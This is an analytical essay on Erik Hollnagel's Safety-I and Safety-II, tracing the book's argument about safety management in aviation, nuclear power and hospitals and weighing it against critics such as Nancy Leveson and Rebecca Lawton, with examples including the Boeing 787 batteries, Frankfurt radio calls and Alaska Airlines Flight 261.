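# Erik Hollnagel's Safety-I and Safety-II (2014): its argument and its reception

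## The book and its two definitions of safety

*Safety-I and Safety-II: The Past and Future of Safety Management* (2014), by the Danish psychologist and safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (born 1941), is about how organisations in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and health care protect people from accidents. Its main idea is that "safety" has two meanings. In the first, which Hollnagel calls Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. In the second, which he calls Safety-II, a system is safe when it can succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel argues that safety managers have worked almost entirely with Safety-I and now need Safety-II as well.

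### Hollnagel's career

Hollnagel comes from Copenhagen and has a master's degree in psychology from the University of Copenhagen and a doctorate from Aarhus, according to a biographical note by the PreAccident Investigation Podcast (2018). In the early 1980s he and the American psychologist David Woods founded cognitive systems engineering. The field grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's operators had been confused about what was happening inside it, and existing theories of safety could not explain why. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying the people and machines in a control room as one unit, a "joint cognitive system".

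An older influence was Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who shifted attention from accidents as the end of a chain of causes to accidents as outcomes of changing socio-technical systems. A socio-technical system is people, organisations and technology working together, such as a hospital or air traffic control. In *What is the full story behind safety I and safety II*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, two safety researchers go through the book chapter by chapter. One of them, Drew Rae, calls Hollnagel one of Rasmussen's direct intellectual descendants. Rae adds that anyone who studies the people, the organisation and the technology separately will miss important things.

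In the 2000s Hollnagel and Woods helped found resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working through expected and unexpected disturbances. Fourteen researchers held its first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Hollnagel and Woods edited the field's first book in 2006 with Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer who later criticized Safety-II at length. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel explained the field's basic idea that events happen in much the same way whatever their outcome. Even when something goes wrong, the people involved were doing what they thought was right with the information, time and resources they had. So a researcher should first learn how the work goes well. Hollnagel told the interviewer that he came to health care when he was a professor of computer science in Sweden and people at the university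 hospital wanted to improve their risk and safety training.

When the book appeared, Hollnagel was a professor at the University of Southern Denmark and chief consultant at a regional centre for health care quality. According to SKYbrary's *Erik Hollnagel*, he is now professor emeritus at that university, at Linköping University and at the École des Mines in Paris. The publisher's biography for his latest book, *From Safety to Safely* (2026), lists him as scientific director of the Institute of Resilient Systems+ in Seoul.

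### What the definitions say

*Right Flight*, Darby's (2014) review for the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes both of the book's definitions in full. Safety-I is a condition in which the number of adverse outcomes (accidents, incidents and near misses) is as low as possible. To achieve it, people remove whatever could cause a malfunction or a hazard, or else limit the harm that follows from one. Safety-II is a condition in which the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible, and Hollnagel adds that it is "the ability to succeed under varying conditions". People achieve it by working on what makes things go right rather than by preventing failures.

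Most official definitions of safety belong to Safety-I. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as a state in which people have reduced the possibility of harm to an acceptable level and keep it there. The American National Standards Institute defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Hollnagel (2013) starts from this phrase in *Safety-I and Safety-II*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the book.

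The two definitions are nearly equivalent if safety is measured only by counting outcomes. If a hundred flights take off and each either succeeds or fails, every failure avoided is a success gained, so an airline that minimises failures also maximises successes. The two goals differ only when the number of flights can change, since an airline that cancels every flight has no accidents but also no successes. With a fixed number of flights, any difference between the definitions must lie in the word "ability", which refers to a capacity rather than a count, and in the means people use to achieve safety.

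The book's opening chapter does not make this easy to see. The Safety of Work's hosts, Rae and David Provan, report that Hollnagel denies there that success and failure are opposites, yet uses examples in which they are, such as a robbery that either works or does not. Provan's best reading is that an uneventful drive may still have been unsafe, because the driver may have come close to harm. The point is sensible, but a believer in Safety-I who counts near misses would accept it. After two chapters, both hosts were still waiting for a clear account of the alternative.

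### One event in 10,000

The 2013 slides and the two white papers that accompany the book explain the contrast with a simple picture of something that fails once in 10,000 times and goes right the other 9,999. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper for air traffic management, draws the failure as a thin red line beside a large green area. According to the white paper, regulators demand detailed reports on the one failure, special agencies and departments investigate it, large databases store the results, and researchers discuss it in books and at conferences. For the 9,999 successes there are no reporting requirements, few models, fewer methods and "practically no meetings". The white paper calls the usual approach "find and fix", which means looking for the failure, finding its cause, and then removing the cause or putting up a barrier.

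In his slides, Hollnagel notes that investigators commonly hold people responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of the things that go wrong. He asks whether people are also responsible for the same share of the 9,999 events that go right. Hardly anyone investigates this.

The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, and real rates are far above and below it. The same slides put the likelihood of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at 1 in 7,000,000, of core damage in a nuclear reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor year, and of harm from treatment after admission to a hospital at 1 in 10. Part of the case for studying success is that failures have become too rare to learn much from. That is clearly true in commercial aviation, where EUROCONTROL cites 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights in 2012, or one in 500,000. A hospital that harms one patient in ten has plenty of failures to study,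 so the case there is the weaker one that nine admissions in ten still go unstudied.

The picture also assumes that somebody knows how many times something could have gone wrong. Sometimes this is known. According to Hollnagel's slides, Belgian trains stopped at red signals about 13 million times in 2012 and passed them 130 times, or about once in 100,000, with one accident. For most work, nobody records how often something could have gone wrong but did not. Companies commonly divide injuries by hours worked instead, which Rae and Provan think is a poor substitute because one hour may hold many more chances of an accident than another.

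Popular accounts of the idea tend to overlook the 9,999 times things go right. *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives the example of an incident at a machine with a missing guard. Under Safety-I, the investigator finds that the guard was missing, and somebody probably faces discipline. Under Safety-II, the investigator asks why the guard had come off and whether production pressure or haste played a part. These questions are better, but they are still about a failure. An inquiry closer to Hollnagel's definition would look at how people run the machine on the days when nobody gets hurt.

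The people who know about those days are mostly at what Hollnagel calls the sharp end, where pilots, nurses and maintenance technicians do the hazardous work themselves. People at the blunt end plan, manage or regulate the work from a distance. Hollnagel's lecture slides *Resilience Engineering* (2010) place failures at the sharp end in the here and now, and failures at the blunt end earlier and somewhere else, in the management, the company, the authorities or the government. According to a passage of the book that Darby quotes, people at the blunt end have a poor view of the work because they see it from outside, after a considerable delay, and through data that several layers of the organisation have filtered. The result is a gap between work-as-imagined (what managers and designers believe happens) and work-as-done (what does happen).

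### Three ages of safety thinking

In the book's second chapter, Hollnagel explains why safety managers came to ignore the 9,999 through a history in three ages. The scheme comes from the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden. Hollnagel (2010) credits them, with the date 1998, in *Resilience Engineering*, another set of slides from the same lecture series.

The age of technology ran from the Industrial Revolution until some years after the Second World War. Machines were the main danger, and engineers looked for technical means to prevent explosions and structural collapses. They also developed ways to analyse risk, such as the fault tree of 1961, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 ended the feeling that engineers had mastered the risks.

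In the age of human factors that followed, researchers studied the operator, and many came to see people as the weak link. The "obvious" remedy, in the words Darby quotes, was to replace people with automation or demand strict compliance with procedures. Confidence in this remedy "lasted barely a decade". The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, both in 1986, and the collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife made it clear to Hollnagel that one had to consider the organisation too, and the age of safety management began.

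The dates do not quite work. The Tenerife collision supposedly helped to end one of the ages, but it happened in 1977, two years before the accident that supposedly began that age. Hollnagel's 2010 timeline marks the age of safety management with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, although a later slide in the set names Challenger and Chernobyl as the accidents that showed the need for it. Rae and Provan object to all histories of this kind, because safety thinking developed separately in different industries, countries and academic camps, some unaware of the others, and people invented the same ideas several times. Provan found ideas from the 1920s that match some of today's. Rae regards the chapter as a story built to make Hollnagel's own theory look like the next step, and says readers can comfortably skip it.

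That seems right about the history, but Hollnagel's argument needs only two claims, not a tidy sequence. The first is that investigators kept adding new types of cause (a broken part, an operator's mistake, a poor safety culture) while still believing that every accident has a cause they can find and remove, a belief he calls the causality credo. The second is that the older methods suit machines better than people. In the 2010 slides, Hollnagel describes the models of technical systems as formal and the methods for analysing them as validated. He describes the models of human beings as "mainly analogies", and the methods for both people and organisations as "ad hoc, unproven". Rae doubts that the contrast is so sharp, because blaming a broken part without asking about the design process that let it through is already a social choice. Rae concedes that this almost supports Hollnagel's broader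 point.

### The nine chapters and the companion papers

The book then turns to current practice in chapter 3 and to the "myths" of Safety-I in chapter 4, including the root cause and the share of accidents that people attribute to human error. Chapters 5 and 7 form a matching pair at the centre of the book, which Karanikas (2014) describes clearly in *Book Reviews*. Chapter 5 analyses Safety-I in three layers, which are what people observe when they talk about safety (phenomenology), how they explain it (aetiology), and what they assume about the nature of the system (ontology). The ontology includes bimodality, the assumption that a component either works correctly or fails. Chapter 6 argues that these assumptions no longer fit modern systems. Chapter 7 then builds Safety-II in the reverse order, starting from the variability of human work and ending with the things that go right. Chapter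 8 compares the two views and suggests methods, and chapter 9 gives final thoughts. Karanikas stresses that the book offers a way of thinking about safety, not a new method for managing it. A 2018 sequel went further into practice.

Hollnagel had worked out much of this before the book. *A Tale of Two Safeties*, a 2012 working paper published in the journal *Nuclear Safety and Simulation* in 2013, emphasizes habituation, in which people who attend only to failures stop noticing what goes right. The EUROCONTROL white paper applied the distinction to air traffic in 2013. In 2015 Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite applied it to hospitals in a second white paper, also titled *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, and judged that progress on safety there since 2000 had been "glacially slow". The two white papers share the 1-in-10,000 picture and long stretches of identical text, with hospital infections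 in place of runway incursions. Both are useful as statements of what Hollnagel meant, but the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Two complementary views

In a passage quoted by Darby, Hollnagel calls Safety-I and Safety-II "two complementary views of safety rather than two incompatible or conflicting views", though many readers have taken the book as a call to discard Safety-I. Both white papers also recommend combining the two. According to them, a Safety-I approach can still deal with many adverse events, and most existing methods can stay in use, perhaps with a different emphasis.

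Work that calls for Safety-I is easy to find. Corrie Pitzer, a safety consultant who served in the South African military, gave Safety+Health the example of soldiers boarding a helicopter with rifles. They must always point the muzzle down, rather than adapt to the circumstances, because a stray shot through the rotor could kill twenty people.

The two views fit together less well as theories. EUROCONTROL contrasts them in a table in which Safety-I attributes accidents to failures and malfunctions, while under Safety-II things happen in basically the same way regardless of the outcome. The two statements cannot both be true of the same accident. The white paper also calls it meaningless to sort human and organisational components into working and failed ones, which means little of Safety-I can apply wherever people are involved. The most consistent reading applies Safety-I to failures that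 investigators can trace to a part or a broken rule and Safety-II to the rest, but then somebody has to decide which accidents fall under which view. Hollnagel may have abandoned the compromise, since one part of his 2026 book is titled "The futility of accident investigation".

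## What the book says is wrong with Safety-I

Hollnagel argues that under Safety-I, safety managers hold beliefs about accidents that suit simple machines but not hospitals or air traffic control. He calls four of these beliefs myths.

### The four myths

The causality credo is the most general of the four. In his 2013 slides, Hollnagel sets it out in three steps: accidents happen because something has gone wrong, people can find the causes and treat them, and so all accidents are preventable. Companies that aim for "zero harm" accept the whole argument. Hollnagel agrees that something always comes before an accident and leads to it, but he denies that people can always find out what it was. Someone who knows a cause can often predict its effect, but reasoning backwards is harder because different causes can have the same effect. A nurse who finds a puddle on a hospital floor cannot tell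 from the puddle alone whether a pipe leaked or a visitor spilled a drink.

Leveson raised another problem with the conclusion that all accidents are preventable in *Safety III* (2020), a long critique of Hollnagel's books. She argued that engineers can know the cause of an accident and still be unable to remove it, or to do so at a reasonable cost. She cannot think of an engineer who disagrees, and suspects that Hollnagel made the credo up. But she also notes that "zero accidents" is a common goal in workplace safety, so many companies at least talk as though all accidents were preventable.

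The accident pyramid shows how many minor accidents and incidents occur for each serious one. In 1974 the safety researcher Frank Bird published an analysis of 1,753,498 reported accidents in 21 industrial groups. For every serious or disabling injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage. Many safety managers conclude that if they reduce the small incidents at the base, the serious injuries at the top will fall in proportion. Karanikas describes the chapter's subject as the pyramid "and its misinterpretation", so Hollnagel is probably objecting to this inference rather than to Bird's counts. The inference fails whenever large and small accidents have different causes. For example, a refinery that halves its slips and trips by improving the floors does not make an explosion less likely.

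Leveson also rejects the pyramid for complex systems and accuses Hollnagel of relying on it himself when he recommends learning from small, frequent events rather than rare disasters. In the passage she quotes, however, his reason is that frequent events are easier to understand and manage. Her objection still has some force, because learning from small events prevents disasters only if the two have something in common.

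The claim that human error causes about 90 per cent of accidents often starts from a weaker finding. Hollnagel's slides cite the Foundation for Traffic Safety, which reported in 2006 that 90.3 per cent of crashes "involved" human error, including risky driving, inadvertent errors and impaired states. Because nearly every car has a driver, error can be involved in nearly every crash without explaining much. EUROCONTROL adds that error classifications tend not to distinguish error as an outcome from error as a cause. For example, an investigator who says that a car left the road because of driver error may only be redescribing the crash.

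Leveson agrees with Hollnagel on this point and supplies some of the history. In the 1930s, opponents of safer machinery claimed that careless workers caused 85 to 90 per cent of industrial accidents. The companies that investigated the accidents had an obvious interest in blaming workers. She also describes an older case, in which coupling accidents killed 16,000 American railroad workers between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed the workers' negligence and said they could do nothing except tell them to be careful. In 1893 Congress required railroads to fit automatic couplers, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent.

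The remaining myth, the root cause, is what EUROCONTROL calls the strong version of the causality credo. Investigators work backwards from effect to cause until they reach the root cause "or run out of time and money". In Leveson's example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure someone. The choice of root cause is arbitrary, because an investigator could pick the moisture, or go back to whatever let it in, or to the regulator who approved the design. Investigators tend to stop at something easy to prevent, or at a person, because it is hard to trace events back through someone's decision. Leveson is as dismissive of root causes as Hollnagel, and writes that in her own approach "there is no such thing as a root cause".

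### The three layers

Hollnagel uses three layers to work down to what people must assume to find these myths convincing. The top layer is what people observe, which under Safety-I means accidents and injuries. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite find it curious that safety managers try to learn about safety from situations where, by definition, it was missing.

The next layer is how people explain what they observe, and Hollnagel concentrates on two models. In 1931, the insurance employee H. W. Heinrich published the domino model, which depicts an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, starting with the worker's social background and ending with an injury. Removing any domino stops the sequence, and Heinrich thought the middle one, an unsafe act or condition, was the easiest to remove. The psychologist James Reason proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Each slice of cheese is a defence,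 each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Hollnagel's terms, an "active failure" by someone at the sharp end combines with "latent conditions" that were already there.

Each model also gives analysts a way to estimate risk. If accidents are chains of events, the risk is the probability that a component breaks. If they are combinations of active failures and weakened defences, the risk is the probability that the two coincide.

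Leveson thinks the domino and Swiss cheese models are the same, since the holes in the cheese have to line up in order just as the dominoes have to fall in order. The white papers also list her own accident model, STAMP, as an expression of the causality credo, because analysts who use it still reason backwards from consequences to causes. Leveson in turn classes Hollnagel's model as a linear chain of events. If the credo covers every model that involves reasoning backwards from an accident, it covers nearly all accident investigation and no longer identifies what was wrong with the domino model in particular.

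The deepest layer consists of three assumptions about the world. Decomposability is the assumption that people can understand a system by taking it apart, just as they built it by putting parts together. EUROCONTROL accepts that this has had some success with machines but denies that it works for organisations, tasks or events. Leveson replies that every system has parts, but that some properties of the whole can't be predicted by studying the parts separately. The weight of an aircraft is the sum of the weights of its components, but nobody can predict gridlock on a motorway by studying single cars. She believes safety is like gridlock in this respect. EUROCONTROL and Leveson therefore both think safety depends on how the parts interact, and they disagree mainly about whether engineers can analyse the interactions. Leveson is confident that they can, with better tools.

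A light bulb is bimodal because it either works or has failed. Hollnagel criticises safety managers for thinking of people in the same way and calling their failures "human error". A nurse who skips a routine check to reach a patient who has stopped breathing has neither worked nor failed in this sense. Leveson answers that engineers do not think like this even about machines, because a component can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to an accident if the specification is unsafe. She also finds it ironic that Hollnagel himself divides everything into what "goes right" and what "goes wrong". But he is dividing outcomes, and he can consistently do that without dividing the actions that lead to them in the same way.

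The last assumption, predictability, is that events follow a fixed order that designers know in advance. Leveson accepts that designers assume this about some hardware but cannot believe that any engineer assumes it about people.

### Intractable systems and automation

Hollnagel argues in chapter 6 that these assumptions fail because more and more systems are intractable, meaning that people only partly know how the systems work and that the systems change before anyone can finish describing them. In a passage that Leveson quotes, he gives an assembly line and a suburban railway as examples of tractable systems, and financial markets and emergency management after a natural disaster as examples of intractable ones. Nobody can write complete instructions for an intractable system, so the people in it have to work some things out for themselves.

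Leveson objects that engineers do know how aeroplanes work, because they designed them. If they did not, she argues, they certainly should not ask an operator to run one. She adds that governments plan their emergency services in advance, including supplies, communications and trained staff. They do, but a plan does not settle what a rescue team will do when it finds a bridge down. Hollnagel also limits his claim about incomplete instructions to the "human and organisational parts" of a system, so it does not cover the aeroplane itself.

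The historical part of his argument is less convincing. According to EUROCONTROL, safety managers developed their ideas between about 1965 and 1985, when industrial systems were fairly simple and mostly independent of one another. Traffic and computing have grown enormously since then, and yearly traffic at aerodromes in 15 EU states more than doubled between 1978 and 2008. Pedersen (2016), in *Standardisation or Resilience?*, distinguishes this argument from another that supporters of Safety-II use, which is that the world is complex by nature. If so, it was already complex in 1970. EUROCONTROL partly concedes this when it says that the old assumptions "probably never were completely correct". Pedersen, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, holds that stability and change always occur together. For example, a surgical team counts its swabs the same way every time but improvises when the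 patient starts to bleed.

Hollnagel's argument about automation better explains why the problem might be getting worse. In EUROCONTROL's version, more powerful technology and rising demand make tasks more complex, while human abilities stay roughly the same. When people can no longer cope unaided, designers add automation. This gives the system more functions and more connections between them, and its owners use any spare capacity to run it harder, so the task becomes more complex again. Europe's air traffic programme, for example, set out to triple capacity, halve costs and make flying ten times safer, but a change for one goal affects the others.

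The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the difficulty in 1983. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which are often the ones the designer understood least. EUROCONTROL extends the point to procedures. A manager who writes instructions for every foreseeable case still leaves staff to handle the unforeseeable ones.

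Hollnagel writes that people deliberately build systems they cannot control, such as fighter aircraft that are unstable in flight. This is a poor example, as Leveson points out, because computers control these aircraft, which would otherwise crash every time. It still fits Bainbridge's argument well enough, because the pilot cannot simply take over if the computers fail.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

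A case in Hollnagel's slides tests several of these arguments. In December 2012 and January 2013, batteries on several Boeing 787 airliners were damaged or caught fire, and on 16 January the US aviation regulator grounded American 787s. Boeing had estimated the probability of a battery failure at 10⁻⁷. Two batteries failed in the first 52,000 flight hours, a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or nearly 400 times the estimate. If the true rate had been 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

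More than 500 engineers and other experts then spent over 200,000 hours looking for a root cause, nearly four times as long as the aircraft had flown. They had not found one when Hollnagel made the slides in 2013. The remedy was an improved battery that worked at a lower temperature, inside a stainless steel box vented outside the aircraft.

The search is good evidence against the belief that people can find any cause if they look hard enough. The estimate is an example of what EUROCONTROL calls "illusory precision". Leveson also distrusts such figures, because analysts often assume that failures are independent and that the system was built and maintained properly.

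But the remedy, a steel box around the battery, belongs to Safety-I, which includes containing the effects of a hazard. Engineers did not need to know why a battery had burned to protect the aircraft from the next fire. So although root cause analysis failed on the 787 in 2013, Safety-I as a whole worked reasonably well. The case also has little to do with intractable organisations, since a battery is the kind of component that Hollnagel accepts can be bimodal. EUROCONTROL mentions the case only as an exception, because engineers usually succeed in tracing technical failures.

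### Leveson's straw man charge

Leveson's main objection is that Safety-I does not exist. In 40 years of safety engineering, she has not found an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes. Engineers start from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as a release of toxic gas from a chemical plant. They look for hazards during design and try to eliminate them. If they cannot, they try to make the hazards rarer, then to control them, and finally to limit the damage. Every industry also investigates its accidents, but in her account this is a small part of the work.

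Leveson traces the approach partly to the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missiles entering service, 4 of the 71 had blown up in their silos during testing. Repairing the faults that investigators found would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the system. Waiting for accidents and then fixing their causes was too expensive, and with nuclear weapons it was unacceptable. In 1966 the Department of Defense required a safety programme in every contract to develop or modify a system. Leveson also cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963. The Navy had been losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime, but by 2020 it had not lost one that was in the programme.

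In a passage Leveson quotes, Hollnagel calls Safety-I reactive because it deals only with what "has gone wrong or could go wrong". This wording supports her criticism, since an engineer who deals with what could go wrong is not reacting to anything. "Reactive" is therefore a mistaken description of the engineering in her examples.

Leveson says Hollnagel made this mistake because he confused workplace safety with the safety of designed systems. Workplace safety deals with falls, strains and protective equipment, and the dominoes and the pyramid come from that field. Engineers who design aircraft or reactors have different training, methods and regulators, and the two groups have had little contact since about the 1930s. She thinks Hollnagel describes workplace safety well, including the habit of blaming workers who did not follow procedures.

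The confusion does not account for everything, and some of the best evidence against Leveson comes from her own paper. In a table comparing the approaches, she writes that safety engineers today explain accidents by "linear chains of failure events" and look for the root cause. She admits that Hollnagel has described common practice on this point. She also discusses the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The official report gave four causes, all things the crew did or failed to do. One was that they did not go back to basic radio navigation when the automated system became confusing. Leveson asks why the confusing automation was not given as the cause instead. Hollnagel could have asked the same question, and the example concerns a designed system, not workplace safety. Her charge therefore succeeds against his claim that safety work is reactive, but much less well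 against what he says about chains of causes, root causes and human error.

### Lawton's defence and the evidence from health care

Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, defends Safety-I in a different way. Lawton, a psychologist at the University of Leeds, agrees that hospitals often manage safety badly but denies that the theory is to blame. Her evidence begins with her doctoral research on British shunters, the railway workers who couple and uncouple trains. In the late 1980s about 1 in 1,000 of them died at work each year. Lawton trained as a shunter and spent many hours in their cabins to find out why they broke the rules. She found that their radios did not work, curved sidings hid the driver from view, and the coupling poles were sometimes so awkward that shunters had to stand between the carriages. She was studying work-as-done years before the term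 became popular, and her supervisor was James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model.

She argues that hospital managers have ignored what Reason and others taught. Staff report few incidents, investigations are often poor, and organisations seldom respond by redesigning equipment or tasks. Instead, they write new procedures and retrain or discipline people, even when their own investigators have identified other factors. Hospitals also tackle harms one at a time. For example, a ward may reduce falls by restricting patients' movement, but the patients then go home weaker and fall there.

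Hollnagel is writing about what safety managers do as well as what theorists meant, so this defence leaves much of his complaint unanswered. His explanation of what managers do is less convincing. If a hospital's response has little to do with the causes its investigators found, a mistaken theory of causes cannot be the main reason for that response. Cost, habit and the convenience of blaming someone are at least as likely.

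Hollnagel's criticism of Safety-I should fit health care best, but even there it fits only partly. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite say that hospitals adopted the domino and Swiss cheese models from industry around 2000, when other industries were beginning to doubt them. The models appealed to doctors, who were used to diagnosing the cause of a disease and treating it. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, Leveson replies that medicine has never been mainly reactive either, because hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they sterilise their instruments. She concedes that their preventive methods are less systematic than those of most other industries. Mainstream patient safety, as Pedersen describes it, also involves a great deal of prevention through guidelines, checklists and fail-safe procedures, as well as incident reporting.

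Hollnagel and his co-authors had partly answered this objection by 2015. Their account of Safety-I includes identifying hazards in advance to eliminate or contain them, so sterilising instruments counts as Safety-I. On that definition Safety-I exists, but it is no longer purely reactive. The criticism of standardisation fits hospitals best, since Pedersen agrees that patient safety programmes have mainly aimed to reduce variation in how people work. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite report that some public health systems have more than 2,000 official policies in force, and argue that the system would shut down if staff had to use all of them continuously.

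## Why everyday work usually goes right

According to Hollnagel, most work goes right because people keep adjusting it to conditions that nobody planned for. He argues that the same adjustments occasionally combine to cause accidents. His critics rarely deny that people adjust, but they disagree with him about what this implies.

Hollnagel worked out most of the argument six years before the book, in *From protection to resilience* (2008). He contrasted two explanations of why systems are safe. Under "Theory W", systems are safe because designers have foreseen every contingency, the procedures are complete, and staff behave as they were trained to. Under "Theory Z", they are safe because people overcome design flaws, interpret procedures to suit the situation, and notice when something is going wrong. The book's account of Safety-II, as Darby quotes it, repeats the Theory Z list almost unchanged.

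Hollnagel starts from intractable systems, where people have to adjust what they do because no instructions are complete. Their time, information and staff are limited, so their adjustments are approximate. These are usually good enough, which is why most work succeeds. Occasionally, several adjustments coincide in a way nobody expected, and something goes wrong. In his 2013 slides, Hollnagel compares these adjustments to walking through a crowd, where people avoid collisions by constantly responding to one another.

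He uses the term "performance variability" for the resulting variation in how people and organisations work. Much of it has a purpose, and the slides list three: avoiding harm, compensating for something missing, and creating conditions that may help later. The 2008 paper also includes less deliberate sources, such as fatigue, boredom, noise, and colleagues' expectations about how much effort is acceptable.

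### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

EUROCONTROL traces the influence of work-as-imagined, which is how managers and designers picture a job, to the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. Taylor broke jobs into small steps to find the most efficient way to do each one. By the 1930s time-and-motion studies had made this a practical technique. Many managers came to believe that once an expert had analysed a job, the worker only had to follow the instructions.

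The same idea suggests a way to manage safety, which Taylor did not consider. If the plan is correct and complete, an accident means that someone or something departed from it, and the remedy is to make the work follow the plan again.

Industrial disputes provide evidence that plans are seldom complete. The risk specialists Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) point out in *Variability* that workers can disrupt a business by following every regulation to the letter. If work-as-imagined described the job adequately, working to rule would not disrupt the business.

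Managers at the blunt end have trouble seeing the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and only partly because of distance and delay. Hollnagel points out that nobody notices a shortcut that succeeds, and the organisation may even tacitly encourage it. If the shortcut fails, people blame the worker for violating a procedure. A manager who learns about the work from incident reports will therefore mainly see shortcuts that went wrong, and may easily conclude that shortcuts make work dangerous.

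### A shorter radio call

Hollnagel gives an example of such a shortcut from German air traffic control. A controller handling arrivals at Frankfurt should greet a flight with "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved", which takes about 4.7 seconds. In practice the controller may say "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which starts with a local word for hello and takes about 3.0 seconds.

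Saving 1.7 seconds matters because the frequency is so busy. At peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive each hour, and each needs about 14 transmissions, not counting the pilots' readbacks. With 700 calls an hour, saving one second on each would free more than 11 minutes. If every call were as long as the standard greeting, the controller would be talking for almost 55 minutes of every hour. Most calls are probably shorter, but the frequency still has little room for full phrases and readbacks.

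Hollnagel calls this kind of choice an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Thoroughness is time spent recognising the situation and planning what to do, and efficiency is time spent doing it. A controller who plans for too long runs out of time to handle the traffic, while one who plans too little may act on a mistaken assumption. Hollnagel finds such trade-offs in every profession and at every level, including top management.

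The shortened call leaves out "Langen Radar identified", which tells the pilot who is speaking and that the controller has found the aircraft on radar. It also leaves out "cleared" and "approved", which show that the controller is giving permission. A pilot who flies to Frankfurt every day can fill in the missing words, but a visiting crew may not be able to. The shortcut still saves time overall. If a misunderstanding took ten seconds to clear up, more than about one call in six would have to go wrong before the controller lost time. The serious risk is a misunderstanding that nobody notices. Hollnagel does not estimate how often that happens, so his figures explain why a controller would shorten the call but do not establish that it is safe.

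### Emergent outcomes

According to EUROCONTROL, some accidents are emergent, meaning that nobody can explain them by breaking the system into parts and finding the one that failed. An emergent accident may depend on conditions that existed together for only a moment, such as a crowded radio frequency, a visiting crew and a shortened call. Investigators arrive after these conditions have gone and have to infer them. Eliminating such conditions may be impossible, but people who understand the normal work may be able to control what produces them.

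Leveson objects that emergent outcomes all have causes and that engineers can usually predict them. For example, the number of aircraft an air traffic system can handle emerges from the interaction of its parts, yet engineers calculate it and design for it. Ale and colleagues argue that an event nobody anticipated may still have been foreseeable, and that often someone merely decided further analysis would cost too much. In their example, a flood in the Netherlands may need both unusually high water and an unusually weak dike. Engineers can estimate the chance of both occurring together, even though neither alone would cause the flood.

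EUROCONTROL is right that momentary conditions are hard to recover after an accident, but the accident still had causes. The idea is still useful for explaining how several ordinary variations, each harmless alone, can be dangerous together.

### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to describe such combinations. The title of his 2008 slide set, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, shows how the meaning of the acronym changed. In chapter 7 of the book, he uses the method to explain how outcomes emerge.

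An analyst first lists the functions, or activities, that a piece of work requires, and draws each as a hexagon. The corners stand for six aspects. Applied to the radio call, they might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | An arriving aircraft calls the controller |
| Output | What the function produces | An arrival clearance |
| Precondition | What must already be true | The controller has identified the aircraft on radar |
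| Resource | What the function needs or uses | A controller and a free radio frequency |
| Control | What guides the function | The rules for radio phrases |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | A few seconds before the next call |

The analyst then connects the hexagons wherever the output of one function becomes an aspect of another. For example, the clearance becomes an input to the pilot's task of flying the approach. The analyst also considers how each function normally varies and whether the variations could reinforce or weaken one another. Hollnagel calls the reinforcement functional resonance, after resonance in physics, where small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go higher.

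### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

One FRAM diagram in Hollnagel's slides is about an aircraft's jackscrew, a threaded rod that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. The example comes from Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007) had analysed the accident with FRAM in *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*.

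The diagram connects the movement of the jackscrew to lubrication, checks for looseness between the screw and nut, replacement of the part, approval of maintenance intervals, and the aircraft's design and certification. The official findings match most of these connections. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US accident investigation board to the aviation regulator, the nut's threads wore away because the airline had not lubricated the assembly enough. The airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications, which made a missed or poor lubrication more likely to cause excessive wear. It had also lengthened the interval between checks, which let the wear continue undetected. The regulator had approved both changes.

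Hollnagel's diagram does not match the board's findings exactly. It includes the mechanics' high workload, which the board did not list among the causes. It also includes the label "redundant design", but the board found that the aircraft had no fail-safe mechanism for a total loss of the threads.

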